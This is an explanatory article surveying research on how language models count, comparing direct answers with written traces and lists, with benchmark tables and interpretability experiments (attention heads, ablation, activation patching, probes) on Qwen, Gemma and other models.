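How a model records its progress determines what it still has to track. If it writes explicit numbers, the current total is in the text and the model only has to copy it or write the next number, but it still has to keep its place in the input. Each number depends on the one before, so a wrong increment carries through to the final total unless the model corrects it.

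Tally marks make the update easier because the model adds one stroke for each target without needing the running total. At the end, however, it has to count a row of identical strokes, which is much like the task Dai and Fan use to measure counting capacity. A tokenizer may also merge neighbouring strokes.

An unnumbered list separates the items and records which ones the model has found, but the model still has to keep the total in its hidden states or work it out at the end. It can get that total badly wrong even when the list is almost exactly the right length. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 listed the objects in images and also stated how many there were. The length of the list differed from the true total by an average of 0.04 objects for GPT-6.1 and 0.02 for Sonnet 5.5, while the totals they stated were off by 7.78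 and 10.48.

The list doesn't always need numbers, though. Shan and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers from scratch to count three target characters in shuffled 256-character passages of Shakespeare. With the same architecture and training budget, a model that first listed the targets in order, without numbers, reached 95% accuracy, while one that answered directly levelled off at 21%. The passages contained at most ten targets, so the result doesn't show that unnumbered lists work for long counts. There is also evidence that hidden states in larger models track progress through an unnumbered list.

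Shan and colleagues' list also contained only the targets. This makes the trace shorter than one that copies every character, but the model has to skip the non-targets without writing anything.

### The cost in text

A written count gets longer with each item it lists. In Zhang and colleagues' traces, GPT-4o mini often wrote about 20 tokens for a single letter. At that rate, a string of 1,000 letters would need about 20,000 tokens. Computation grows faster than the text because each new token can attend to everything before it. For n input tokens and t written ones, the number of comparisons grows roughly as (n + t)².

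More steps also mean more chances to make a mistake. If each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, Shan and colleagues estimate the chance of a correct count as

(1 − γ)^N.

If each step has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of completing every step without an error is about 90% for 10 items and 37% for 100. This estimate is rough, since errors may cluster and a model may correct some of them.

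Limits on the length of a reply can also cut a count short. When Dai and Fan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only an integer, it wrote out its counting in prose anyway, and 400 of its 460 replies hit the length limit before they were complete. Its measured counting capacity in that experiment was between 39 and 65 items, depending on the answer format. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its capacity was between 320 and 424.

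## How much does written counting improve accuracy?

The gain depends mostly on how many items there are to count. Models often count two or three items correctly without writing out the count, so writing it out improves accuracy little. It can take a model from almost never right to almost always right when there are ten or twenty items.

### Records in a passage

Shan and colleagues tested how well models count scattered audit records, using 14 counts from 1 to 20 and eight passage lengths up to 20,000 tokens. They made 30 passages for each combination of count and length, with no city repeated within a passage, and gave every model the same passages with the trace on and with it off. Ten of the 12 "groups" are single models tested both ways, and the other two are pairs of related models. The comparison used 80,640 replies, and a reply without a readable total counted as wrong.

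In the 1,000-token passages, median direct accuracy fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. These passages are well under 1,000 words, so direct answers fail when there are many records, even if there is little text to search. Averaged over all counts and lengths, the trace raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group. The table gives the averages for three of the groups and their results on passages with five records.

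| Model | All passages, direct | All passages, trace | 5 records in 1,000 tokens, direct | 5 records in 1,000 tokens, trace | 5 records in 20,000 tokens, direct | 5 records in 20,000 tokens, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 29.2% | 79.4% | 36.7% | 100% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 28.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 73.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B (pair) | 50.1% | 78.1% | 73.3% | 96.7% | 16.7% | 70.0% |

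Each five-record figure comes from only 30 passages. Gemma-4-E4B's improvement on the long passages, from 33.3% to 43.3%, is only three more correct answers and could easily be chance. The other differences are too large to be easily explained by chance.

Writing also helped much more than using a bigger model. Qwen3-32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but its direct answers were right only 47.7% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the smaller model. When the smaller model wrote out a trace before answering, it was right 94.4% of the time.

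The averages depend on the mix of counts in the test. Written counting didn't improve Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on passages with five records in 1,000 tokens, because its direct answers were already right on all 30. Over the full range of counts and lengths, its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 98.8%.

### Longer passages

Shan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B on passages of 1,000 to 100,000 tokens. The trace raised average accuracy from 29.1% to 72.7% for Qwen and from 39.7% to 87.6% for Gemma, but these averages include the shorter passages, where both models scored at least 98% with a trace. On passages of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens, the trace still helped a great deal but no longer made the count reliable. The published averages imply that it raised accuracy at these lengths from about 13% to 50% for Qwen and from about 26% to 78% for Gemma.

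The trace lowered Qwen's accuracy in one of the most extreme conditions, a single record in 100,000 tokens. Qwen was right on 22 of 30 passages when it answered directly and on 14 when it wrote a trace. In 12 of the 16 failures with a trace, it reached the output limit of 4,096 tokens, and in nine of those it was repeating phrases. The set-up may also explain part of the decline, because Qwen's original context was 32,768 tokens and the researchers ran this test without YaRN, a technique for extending that limit. In a separate run with YaRN, the trace gave higher average accuracy at every length.

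Direct answers were sometimes more accurate on longer passages. With 20 records, Gemma-4-31B got none of the 30 passages right at 5,000 tokens, 21 right at 8,000 and none at 15,000. Shan and colleagues did not identify the cause. If the model tended to answer "20" at some lengths, that would produce this pattern, and the 21 correct answers would not be evidence of counting.

In 2024, Barbero and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5's accuracy on counting tasks fell quickly as the inputs got longer, even when the prompt asked for written steps. The model had to add up a row of ones, count the ones in a row, count ones mixed with zeros, and count how often a word occurred in a sentence. The researchers tried prompts that asked only for the answer, prompts that asked for steps, and prompts that also included worked examples.

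The worked examples may have been part of the problem. They divided the ones into groups of five, so that a sum of twelve ones became 2 × 5 + 2 = 12. To follow this method, the model has to copy exactly five identical symbols into each group and stop at the right place, with no numbers to help it keep track.

Developers have since trained models to write long traces before answering, and the models in Shan and colleagues' study typically list the records one by one. This training has made written counting much more accurate, at least for items that a model can tell apart. The comparison with 2024 is not straightforward, though, because Dai and Fan still measured a median gain of zero on identical symbols, such as a row of ones.

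### Letters in words

Models that count letters directly are much less reliable when a letter occurs more than once. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. The models had to reply with only the letters and their totals, and an answer was correct only if every total was right. The best model, GPT-4o, failed on 17% of the words, and most of the others failed on more than half.

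Word frequency had almost no correlation with errors (−0.05 to 0.02). The best predictor of errors was the number of repeats, meaning the number of letters in the word minus the number of distinct letters, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.72. *CharBench* (2025) likewise found that word length and the true count mattered more than how the tokenizer split the word. If the difficulty lies in adding up repeated letters, a written running count should help.

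Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, compared written reasoning with other ways of improving letter counts. They asked nine models how often a given letter occurred in each of 500 English words. When the reply format was unrestricted, GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time and the eight open models between 27.2% and 60.8%. When the models were prompted to reason, GPT-4o's accuracy approached 100% and the open models improved noticeably. For example, Llama 3 counted two a's in "confusable" when it answered directly, but correctly counted one when it spelled the word out first.

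The test contained very few large counts, so these figures need careful interpretation. Each word contained the letter being counted at least once, and 1.22 times on average, so the correct answer must have been 1 for at least 78% of the words. A program that always answered "1" would have beaten every open model and come close to GPT-4o. The models therefore made many errors on letters that occurred only once. GPT-4o's near-perfect score with reasoning includes at most 110 words in which the letter being counted was repeated.

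Xu and Ma also fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 on 10,000 examples of a single task. Training on letter occurrences raised its accuracy on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 35.0% at counting the distinct letters in a word, and from 74.6% to 64.4% at counting all the letters. The training examples included written reasoning before each answer, so the experiment did not test whether training can improve direct answers.

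Putting four or eight solved examples in the prompt helped the open models count the occurrences of a letter, but made most models worse at counting distinct letters. Prompts that asked for reasoning improved results on all four of Xu and Ma's tasks, including checking whether a word contained a given string of letters. Generating several reasoning traces and taking the most common answer was the most consistent method, although adding more traces brought no clear further gain.

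### Newer commercial models

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that shop through a website's graphical interface. Before the main experiment, they used letter counting to check that the models' reasoning settings made a difference. They asked six commercial models to count the r's and the w's in "raspberry", the w's in "waspbewwy", the s's in "laspbelly" and the b's in "baspbebbby". Each model answered each question 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it set to high, without tools. Overall accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with it set to high.

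The researchers also checked where the models worked letter by letter. They searched both the visible answers and the traces for places where a model spelled the word out, marked the target letters or went through the positions.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Letter-by-letter work in visible answer, reasoning off | Letter-by-letter work in trace, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
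| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of these models still counted in writing with reasoning turned off. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through the letters in every visible answer, so its perfect score with reasoning off doesn't show how accurate it is when it answers directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped this step in 13% of its replies and was still right, but those questions may have been easier. Across all six models, the share of replies with letter-by-letter work in either the reasoning or the visible answer rose from 59.4% with reasoning off to 94.0% with it on high, while the share with such work in the visible answer hardly changed.

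According to Halimeh and colleagues, the more often a model already worked through the letters with reasoning off, the less it gained from reasoning, and this inverse relationship was almost perfect. The Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini fit that pattern, but GPT-5.4 does not. With reasoning off, it almost never worked through the letters visibly, yet it was right slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which usually did.

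With reasoning off, GPT-5.4's accuracy varied sharply from word to word. It was right 99 times out of 100 on "laspbelly" and 90 times on "baspbebbby", so it can often count letters in invented words without writing them out. But it was wrong all 100 times on "waspbewwy". With reasoning set to high, it made no errors on any of the words.

When the study appeared in September 2026, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was already available. But most of the tested models reached 100% with reasoning on, so words of nine or ten letters are now too easy to show much difference between strong models. Hou, Hu and Zhang report in *SubTokenTest* that models still struggle with character-level tasks despite better reasoning. Their benchmark covers practical uses, such as reading maps drawn in text characters and interpreting tables, which require more than counting the letters in one short word.

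### Other differences between the two conditions

Experiments that compare answers with and without a written trace rarely change only the trace. In Shan and colleagues' main comparison, the models picked the most probable token at every step when they answered directly, but chose tokens partly at random when they wrote a trace. Random choices can introduce mistakes into a trace, but they can also keep a model from getting stuck in a loop.

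Shan and colleagues' test of unnumbered bullet lists removes this difference. With the built-in trace switched off, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B read 300 passages of about 10,000 tokens, each with 1 to 10 records, and always picked the most probable token. Qwen produced a complete, correctly ordered list and the right total for 297 passages, and Gemma did so for 229. When the two models answered directly on ten passages with ten records each, neither got any right. A prompt that asks for a list can therefore be enough for high accuracy, without random sampling or a special thinking mode.

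A smaller problem is that, for GLM and Ministral, Shan and colleagues compared a version of the model that answers directly with a separate version that its developer had trained to reason. That training could have changed more than whether the model writes a trace. Leaving out both pairs only narrows the range of average gains from 28–63 points to 31–63.

The output limits put the trace at a disadvantage. Shan and colleagues allowed 64 tokens for a direct answer, which is plenty for a single total, and 4,096 for a trace, which was sometimes too few. Xu and Ma's standard limit was only 128 tokens, so a model that spelled out a long word with a comment on each letter could run out of space.

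The wording of the question also affects the baseline. Xu and Ma tried six wordings of the letter question, none of which asked for reasoning, and Llama 3's accuracy ranged from 22.4% to 55.4%. If a model can reply freely, some wordings may prompt it to start spelling the word. The gain from written counting then looks smaller because the baseline already includes some written counting.

Memorized answers can make direct counting look better than it is. Shan and colleagues avoided this by choosing cities, scores and positions at random. The evidence from letter counting is mixed. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 was right about "raspberry" 95 times out of 100 but never about "waspbewwy", as expected if it had memorized the familiar word. But GPT-5.4-mini counted the r's in "raspberry" correctly only 5 times out of 100. Across all six models, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points on that question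 and by only 11 on the invented "baspbebbby". Halimeh and colleagues' claim that reasoning helped mainly on invented words is therefore too simple.

Tools are a larger problem for informal tests than for these experiments, because a chat app may run a program to count without making this obvious to the user. Xu and Ma found that models specialized in programming solved the counting tasks when asked to write Python code, but failed when asked the same questions in ordinary language. Halimeh and colleagues sent their questions directly to the models with no tools attached. OpenAI and Google also report how many hidden reasoning tokens a model uses, and the median was zero for all four of the OpenAI and Google models with reasoning off. Anthropic doesn't report this number separately.

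Grading is harder when a model counts in its visible answer. Halimeh and colleagues' program ignored the trace and marked a reply correct if it contained the right number as a separate word or digit. If the program searched the whole visible reply, a model that numbered the letters "1, 2, 3" could be marked correct when the right answer was 3, even if it then gave a different total. This could have inflated the scores of the models that spelled words out most often, including both Claude models.

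## What happens inside the model while it lists items?

A model could produce a correct list of records in several ways. It could hold a number in its hidden states and add 1 after each record. It could track only the last record it wrote and search the passage for the next one. Or it could rule out the records it has already written and pick from the rest. All three would give the same text and total, but only the first is counting in the ordinary sense.

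Shan and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B while the models worked on passages of about 10,000 tokens. Their clearest finding is that where the models attend depends on whether they answer directly or write out a list.

### All the records at once, or one at a time

When the model answers directly, some attention heads attend to many records at once just before it gives the total. Shan and colleagues call this broad retrieval. They score each head on how much of its attention goes to records and how evenly it covers them. Let q be the final position, and let m(j) be the sum of the head's attention weights A(q, s) over the tokens s of record j. With N records, the broad retrieval score B is

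M = m(1) + … + m(N)

p(j) = m(j) / M

H = −(p(1) log p(1) + … + p(N) log p(N))

B = M × exp(H) / N.

M is the share of the head's attention that goes to records. H is the entropy of that attention, and exp(H) is the effective number of records the head attends to. It equals N if the head attends to all N records equally, and 1 if it attends to only one. If a head gives 60% of its attention to ten records and divides it evenly among them, B = 0.6 × 10/10 = 0.6. If that 60% all goes to one of the ten, B = 0.6 × 1/10 = 0.06.

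The researchers selected the 32 highest-scoring of Qwen's 1,152 heads. For Gemma, they selected six of the 56 heads that can attend to the whole text, since its other heads attend only to nearby tokens. In both models, the selected heads effectively covered about 80% of the records on average.

A model can cover all the records and still miscount them. At the position where it gives its answer, the average hidden states for neighbouring counts were much closer together when the counts were large. In Qwen, the distance between them around nine records was about 6% of the distance around two, and in Gemma it was about 11%. The variation between passages with the same count shrank much less, so nine is harder to distinguish from ten than two is from three. Shan and colleagues suspect that broad retrieval accumulates noise as records are added, but their measurements mainly show the averages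 moving closer together, as we would also expect if attention represents a count as an average.

When the model writes a list, some heads attend mainly to the record it is about to write. This is targeted retrieval. Let q(k) be the position just before the model writes item k. A head's targeted retrieval score T is simply the attention it gives to the matching record:

T = sum of A(q(k), s) over the tokens s of record k.

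A score of 1 means that all the head's attention goes to the right record. In one ten-record passage, a Qwen head focused mostly on the next record, which received 92%, 89% and 90% of the head's attention to records at three successive steps. The model finds one record, copies it into the trace and then moves on to the next.

These heads attend back to the passage, but a model counting in writing must also use its trace. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes "iteration heads", which attend to the model's earlier text and carry intermediate results forward. A model listing items could need both kinds of head, with iteration heads tracking what it has written and the others fetching the next record from the passage.

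### Switching the heads off

A head can attend to the right record without affecting what the model writes, so Shan and colleagues ablated the heads they had selected and compared the results with those from ablating random heads in the same layers.

For direct answers, they used passages with one to five records that the models had originally counted correctly. Switching off the broad retrieval heads made 67.5% of Qwen's answers wrong, compared with 8.8% when random heads were switched off. The effect in Gemma was smaller, at 33.3% compared with 12.5%.

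For written lists, they selected 128 heads in Qwen and six in Gemma by targeted retrieval score. They switched these heads off just before the model wrote the last record in its list and kept them off for the rest of the reply.

| Increase in failures | Qwen, selected heads | Qwen, random heads | Gemma, selected heads | Gemma, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next record wrong | 60 points | 10 points | 80 points | 6.7 points |
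| Final count wrong | 100 points | 36.7 points | 100 points | 56.7 points |

The results for the next record are good evidence that these heads help the model find it, although there were only ten passages per model. The final counts are harder to interpret because random ablation also caused many wrong totals. The heads also stayed off after the model found the record, so ablating them could have disrupted anything it did afterward.

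With 64 selected heads switched off, Qwen still wrote the correct next record in at least nine of the ten passages, but it got every final count wrong. With 64 random heads off, it got 86.7% of the final counts right. The selected heads must therefore do something besides fetch the next record. They may help the model recognize that no records are left, but the experiment doesn't test this. Gemma depended heavily on a single head. With that head off, it got one next record and one final count right out of ten.

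Shan and colleagues repeated the test on a larger sample with a different task, in which the models had to find, say, the seventh record in a passage. They reselected the heads for this task. While reasoning, Qwen wrote the correct next city only 10.9% of the time with 128 selected heads switched off, compared with 98.1% with random heads switched off. Gemma did so 44.7% of the time with eight selected heads switched off and 87.9% with random ones switched off. Targeted retrieval thus seems to be a general way of going through a passage in order, which the models use even when they aren't asked to count.

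### Moving the model to a later place in its list

The heads need information about which record comes next. In a numbered list, the model could get this from the last number it wrote. Shan and colleagues removed that cue by using unnumbered traces. For Qwen, they found traces in which the model had naturally listed all ten records this way. They prompted Gemma to begin each line with "FOUND:" and told it not to number the records or mention how many it had found.

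They then used patching, which means replacing hidden states from one run with those from another. Suppose a passage mentions Oslo, Lima, Cairo, Quito, Seoul and Paris, in that order. The model has just listed Cairo, so it should write Quito next. The researchers copy the hidden states from a later point, where the model has written Quito, over the states for Cairo. The visible list still ends with Cairo. The model will write Quito if it relies on that text, but it will skip Quito and write Seoul if it relies on the copied states.

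The models usually skipped ahead. The researchers took states from the fourth, sixth and eighth items in ten passages per model, which gave 30 trials each. Qwen continued from the later place in 24 trials and Gemma in 21. When the researchers instead replaced each item's states with its own, which should change nothing, Qwen skipped ahead in none of its trials and Gemma in two. After a skip, the models usually kept going from the new place without further intervention, and the next item was also correct in all 24 of Qwen's cases and 20 of Gemma's 21.

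The patch changed the states at only one layer, the 19th in Qwen and the 21st in Gemma. The researchers also deleted some of the surrounding essay text so that the two items were the same distance from the start. A difference in position therefore can't easily explain the result.

Moving the model backwards through its list also worked. Copying Cairo's states over Quito's should make the model write Quito a second time. Qwen did this in 29 of 30 trials and Gemma in 22, and neither did so in the controls. Gemma then usually continued correctly, but Qwen did so in only five of its 29 cases. Shan and colleagues suggest that repeating a record may prompt Qwen to recheck its list or start again, though they did not test this.

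The effect doesn't depend on the models' thinking mode. With that mode off and a prompt asking for unnumbered bullet points, the forward patch succeeded in 25 of 30 trials for Qwen and 21 of 30 for Gemma, and never in the controls. A weaker version of the effect also appeared in small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch.

These results show that the model's hidden states contain a record of its progress, which it uses to continue the list. When this record differs from the written list, the model mostly follows the record.

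### A place in the list or a number?

The copied states carry information about Quito itself as well as its place as the fourth item. A model could therefore continue correctly without keeping a count, by finding Quito in the passage and going on to the next record. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the patch transfers the record's content together with the model's progress, and that progress can also vary with order and position.

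Some of their other results fit the bookmark explanation. The patch worked best when it covered the whole item, including the city's name. Copying only the last token, or the last four, worked less well. This comparison is imperfect because a longer patch also changes the hidden states more.

The models were also poor at finding a record by its number without writing anything first. With ten records, Qwen was right 13% of the time and Gemma 26%, while guessing would give 10%. If a model can't get from "fifth" to the fifth record in one step, a bare number in its hidden states would not help it much in choosing what to write next. Answering directly isn't quite the same task as continuing a list, so this doesn't rule out a number, but it makes a bookmark look more likely.

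A model could also move through a list by ruling out the items it has already written. Yan and Jia, in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found such a process when models listed facts from memory, such as the cities of a country. The models first recalled all the answers and then suppressed those they had already given. The forward patch result fits this explanation less well. Replacing Cairo's states with Quito's should make Cairo seem to be missing from the list, so a model that picks the first unlisted record should go back to Cairo. Shan and colleagues' models usually went on to Seoul instead. However, the layers below the patch still contained Cairo, so suppression could have played some part.

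Lists of identical items provide a better test of whether a model keeps a number, because one "apple" can't serve as a bookmark for another. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, moved hidden states between two such lists. They copied the states of the last k items in one list over the first k items in another. If a counter carries on from the copied states, the final count should be

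N(source) + N(target) − k.

For example, if the first list has seven apples, the second has five and two are copied, the model should answer 7 + 5 − 2 = 10, even though it is reading a list of five. The researchers scored this prediction by averaging the rise in the probability of the expected answer and the fall in the probability of the original answer, so a complete switch would score 1. With two items copied, Qwen2.5 scored 0.90 when the question came before the list. The count at each item therefore seems to depend on the count at the items before it, as the rule z(i) = z(i−1) + x(i) requires.

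The score was only 0.16 when the question came after the list, and 0.23 when it came first but the researchers copied just one item. The model may build a usable counter mainly when the question comes before the list.

Dai and Fan found something similar in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Replacing the states of the last few items with those from another sequence carried that sequence's count forward. The same edit also worked on an object-tracking task, so it seems to transfer the model's general record of what has happened so far. Editing only the direction from which a probe could read the count almost never changed the answer when the edit was made at the final token, but shifting that direction across all the items changed the answer in three of the models.

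Both studies examined models reading a list in the prompt, so they show that models can carry a count forward in their hidden states, but not that models do this while writing a list of cities. A more decisive test of Shan and colleagues' models would keep the last city the same and change how many records came before it. If the patched model still wrote the same next city but gave a different total, it would be keeping a count separate from its place in the passage.

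### How distinct are the running counts?

Shan and colleagues also tested how well hidden states indicate an item's place in the list. They averaged the states for each place from 1 to 10 and assigned each new state to the place with the closest average. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

In the researchers' most prominent comparison, this method correctly identified an item's place in Qwen's written lists 98% of the time, but a record's place in the passage only 46% of the time when Qwen answered directly. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that writing makes the model's count more precise. The researchers chose the 30 passages because Qwen's traces were correct, complete and numbered in order, so the method could have succeeded by picking up the number Qwen had just written. The two figures also come from different positions in the text and different layers, the 31st for the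 written items and the 13th for the passage.

The difference is smaller in samples that the researchers did not select in this way.

| Hidden states | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the passage, direct answers | 46% | 40% |
| Items in the trace, full sample | 59% | 72% |
| Items in unnumbered bullet lists | 69% | 57% |

Written items are still easier to tell apart than records in the passage, by 13 percentage points in Qwen and 32 in Gemma. Visible numbers can't explain the results for bullet lists. The states also don't depend much on the kind of item. When the researchers used averages from lists of cities to classify items in lists of flowers, accuracy fell by about one point or less in both models. This suggests that the states contain something more general than the names of particular cities. It could be a count or the length of the list so far, since every item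 adds text.

The states for records in the passage should be interpreted even more cautiously. Removing the opening instructions to count left the average states in almost the same arrangement. Without those instructions, the prompt gave the model no cue to count until the question at the end, after it had read the records. Much of what the method detects in the passage may therefore be the order in which records appear.

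A linear probe also predicted a record's place well, with an R² of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.83 for Gemma. But when Shan and colleagues pushed the last record's states along the probe's direction, they could not reliably raise or lower the answer. They tested only ten three-record passages per model. For written lists, the patching results are stronger evidence than the 98%, because they show that changing the states changes what the model does.

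### Counting in parts

A model can also combine silent and written counting. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) divided lists of identical words into parts with a vertical bar, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple". They told the model to write the number of items in each part and then add the numbers, a strategy named after "System 2", psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. The model never writes out the individual apples, so it has to count each part in its hidden states.

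Each part had six to nine items for open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which counted shorter lists almost perfectly. The researchers tested lists with and without dividers, and asked the models for either the total alone or written steps.

| Model | Items | Undivided, total only | Undivided, written steps | Divided, total only | Divided, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
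| Qwen2.5-7B | 21–30 | 13% | 11% | 13% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21–30 | 49% | 34% | 5% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21–30 | 70% | 50% | 5% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21–30 | 54% | 46% | 89% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For most models, dividers and written steps each helped little alone but helped a great deal together. The dividers gave the model places to stop. With undivided lists, the model was only told to count step by step, so it had to find its own way to split up a row of identical words.

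Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has extra training in mathematics, did better on divided lists when it gave only the total. It may be able to add the parts internally. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did well without visible steps, but it reasons before answering by default, so it may not have answered directly.

Dividers and written steps let the models count longer lists accurately, but there was still a limit. With both, Qwen2.5-7B got only 24% of lists of 41 to 50 items right. Most of the models' mistakes were in the counts for individual parts. Once GPT-4o had written those counts, it always added them correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the five main models at adding them, did so correctly 86% of the time.

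Hasani and colleagues then traced how the counts moved through Qwen2.5-7B. To find the count at a word or comma, they copied its hidden state into a simple counting prompt and read the number the model gave. The count rose through each part and started again after the divider, so the last item or the punctuation near it held the count for that part alone. When the model wrote "part 2: 4", its attention peaked at the last item and comma of the second part. When it wrote the total, it attended to the counts it had written and very little to the original list.

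This restart may explain why dividers often made direct answers worse. The model has several small counts but no written record of them to add up. On divided lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6% of Llama 3 8B's wrong totals equaled the size of the largest part. Only 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's did, so this explanation fits Llama much better.

Interventions supported the rest of the account. When the researchers set the states of a part's last item and comma to zero, Qwen2.5-7B became much less likely to write the right count for that part. They also blocked attention heads one at a time. In layer 22, one head mattered most for writing the part counts and another mattered most for adding them.

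Finally, they swapped hidden states between two written answers. In their example, one answer had part counts of 7, 4 and 8, totaling 19, and the other had 5, 6 and 3, totaling 14. They exchanged the hidden states around the second count but not the written numbers. The totals changed to 21 and 12, as if the 4 and the 6 had changed places. This shows that the model adds the counts represented at those positions. It isn't evidence of a separate running total, because the hidden states at a written 6 should represent 6 anyway.

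## Is the final answer read from the written list?

A correct list followed by a correct total doesn't prove that the model got the total from the list, because it could have computed the total while reading the input. Under Xue and colleagues' construction hypothesis, the model has no count until it writes one. Under their readout hypothesis, it already has a count, and the trace only helps it output that count as the answer.

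### How much each letter matters

Xue and colleagues compared the hypotheses using their task of deciding which of two letters appeared more often. In the basic version, the model saw 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. Other versions had 20 or 60 letters, a wider or narrower margin, or some irrelevant letters. After every letter except the last, the researchers entered the reply "WAIT" for the model, so it always saw the whole sequence. They split the conversation into two branches at the last letter. The model answered directly in one branch and wrote a trace first in the other. Both branches had the same history, so the trace could only affect what happened after the last letter.

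The researchers scored each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct letter. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives each letter 50% scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Across seven models, the average for direct answers stayed close to 0.69 and was worse than that in all conditions but the two with the widest margins. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, so a model can score worse than 0.69 and still be right more than half the time. For example, a model that always gives its choice 90% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.98. Direct answers also got worse as sequences grew from 20 to 60 letters, even though the margin grew from two letters to six. A trace improved the score at every length and every margin.

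To find out which letters influenced the answer, Xue and colleagues fitted an integration kernel, a set of regression weights with one weight for each position in the sequence. Let y be the model's score for the first target letter minus its score for the second, and let x(i) be +1, −1 or 0, as in the running count. For a sequence of T letters, the regression is

y = b + w(1)x(1) + w(2)x(2) + … + w(T)x(T) + error,

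where b is any constant preference for one of the letters. The researchers used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights, because they had at most 200 sequences per model and condition from which to estimate up to 60 weights.

If every weight has the same value w, the formula reduces to y = b + w × z(T) + error, where z(T) is the final running total. A model that counts every letter equally therefore has a flat kernel. Uneven weights can produce the wrong answer even if the model takes every letter into account. Suppose a sequence has 22 E's and 18 H's, and the last five letters are all H. If those five letters each have a weight of 5 and the others each have a weight of 1, the score is (22 − 13) − 5 × 5 = −16, and the model picks H.

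The kernels for direct answers had roughly this shape, with a small peak at the first letter, low weights through the middle and much higher weights at the end. After a trace, the kernels were nearly flat. They were also higher overall, but height partly reflects how decisive the model's scores are, so the change in shape is the better evidence.

Xue and colleagues measured attention in four of the models, using the heads that attended most to the letters. With or without a trace, attention from the final position went mostly to the first and last letters. With a trace, the model still gave the middle letters their proper weight, so their influence must have reached the answer by another route.

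In one 20-letter trial, Gemma-4-E2B's attention moved through the letters in order as it counted, then again as it rechecked. When it answered, it attended partly to the counts and conclusions it had written. Traces also grew much longer as the number of letters increased, but only slightly shorter as the margin widened, as we would expect if the model recounts the letters every time.

### Could the count already have been there?

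Xue and colleagues favour construction because of these results and because direct answers were so poor. As it reads, the model could store a running count at the latest letter, where it attends most when answering directly. If that count were accurate and usable, the direct answers should have been better.

These results don't rule out a readout problem, though. The model could hold the count in a form that a direct answer can't use, and attention to the latest letter fits that possibility too. "Counting in Writing" did not probe the hidden states for a running count at each turn. Its detailed traces were chosen as illustrations, although most of the others inspected looked similar, and a model can attend to a written count without using it. The kernel doesn't settle the matter either, because high weights on the last letters could mean that the model took in the earlier ones poorly, lost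 them later or failed to use them when it answered.

Dai and Fan's probes suggest that reading the answer from the list becomes less plausible as the list grows. In six open models, they fitted probes on rows of identical items that were short enough for the model to count, then applied them to longer rows. At the earliest layer they examined, the probe's estimate still rose with the true count, but in five of the models it rose only 0.3 to 0.5 times as fast as on the shorter rows. At the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose. No position or layer they probed gave the exact count for the longer rows. A linear probe could miss a count stored in another form, but these results suggest that beyond a certain length the model represents quantity only roughly, which would not be enough to produce an exact answer.

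The evidence for readout is stronger for short lists. Probes have recovered the right count on most of the lists that models got wrong, although some of the probes may have picked up the length of the prompt instead. Both hypotheses could therefore be partly right. Writing might help a model report a count it already has when there are three letters, and build the count when there are forty.

### Erasing the records or the trace

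Shan and colleagues tested more directly what the model uses once it has written its list. They took passages with 1 to 10 records and the traces that Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B had written for them. They then ran the text through the model again, set the hidden states of either the records in the passage or the trace to zero at every layer, and let the model give the total. They repeated the test with unnumbered bullet lists and with their small transformer, which lists target characters without numbering them. The table shows the number of correct totals out of 100.

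| Blanked text | Qwen, thinking trace | Gemma, thinking trace | Qwen, bullet list | Gemma, bullet list | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 | 70 | 100 | 79 | 95 |
| Items in the original input | 97 | 70 | 91 | 62 | 95 |
| The whole trace | 1 | 15 | 12 | 30 | 59 |

Neither model needed the original records to give its total if it had a thinking trace, but both did badly without the trace, even though the passage still contained every record.

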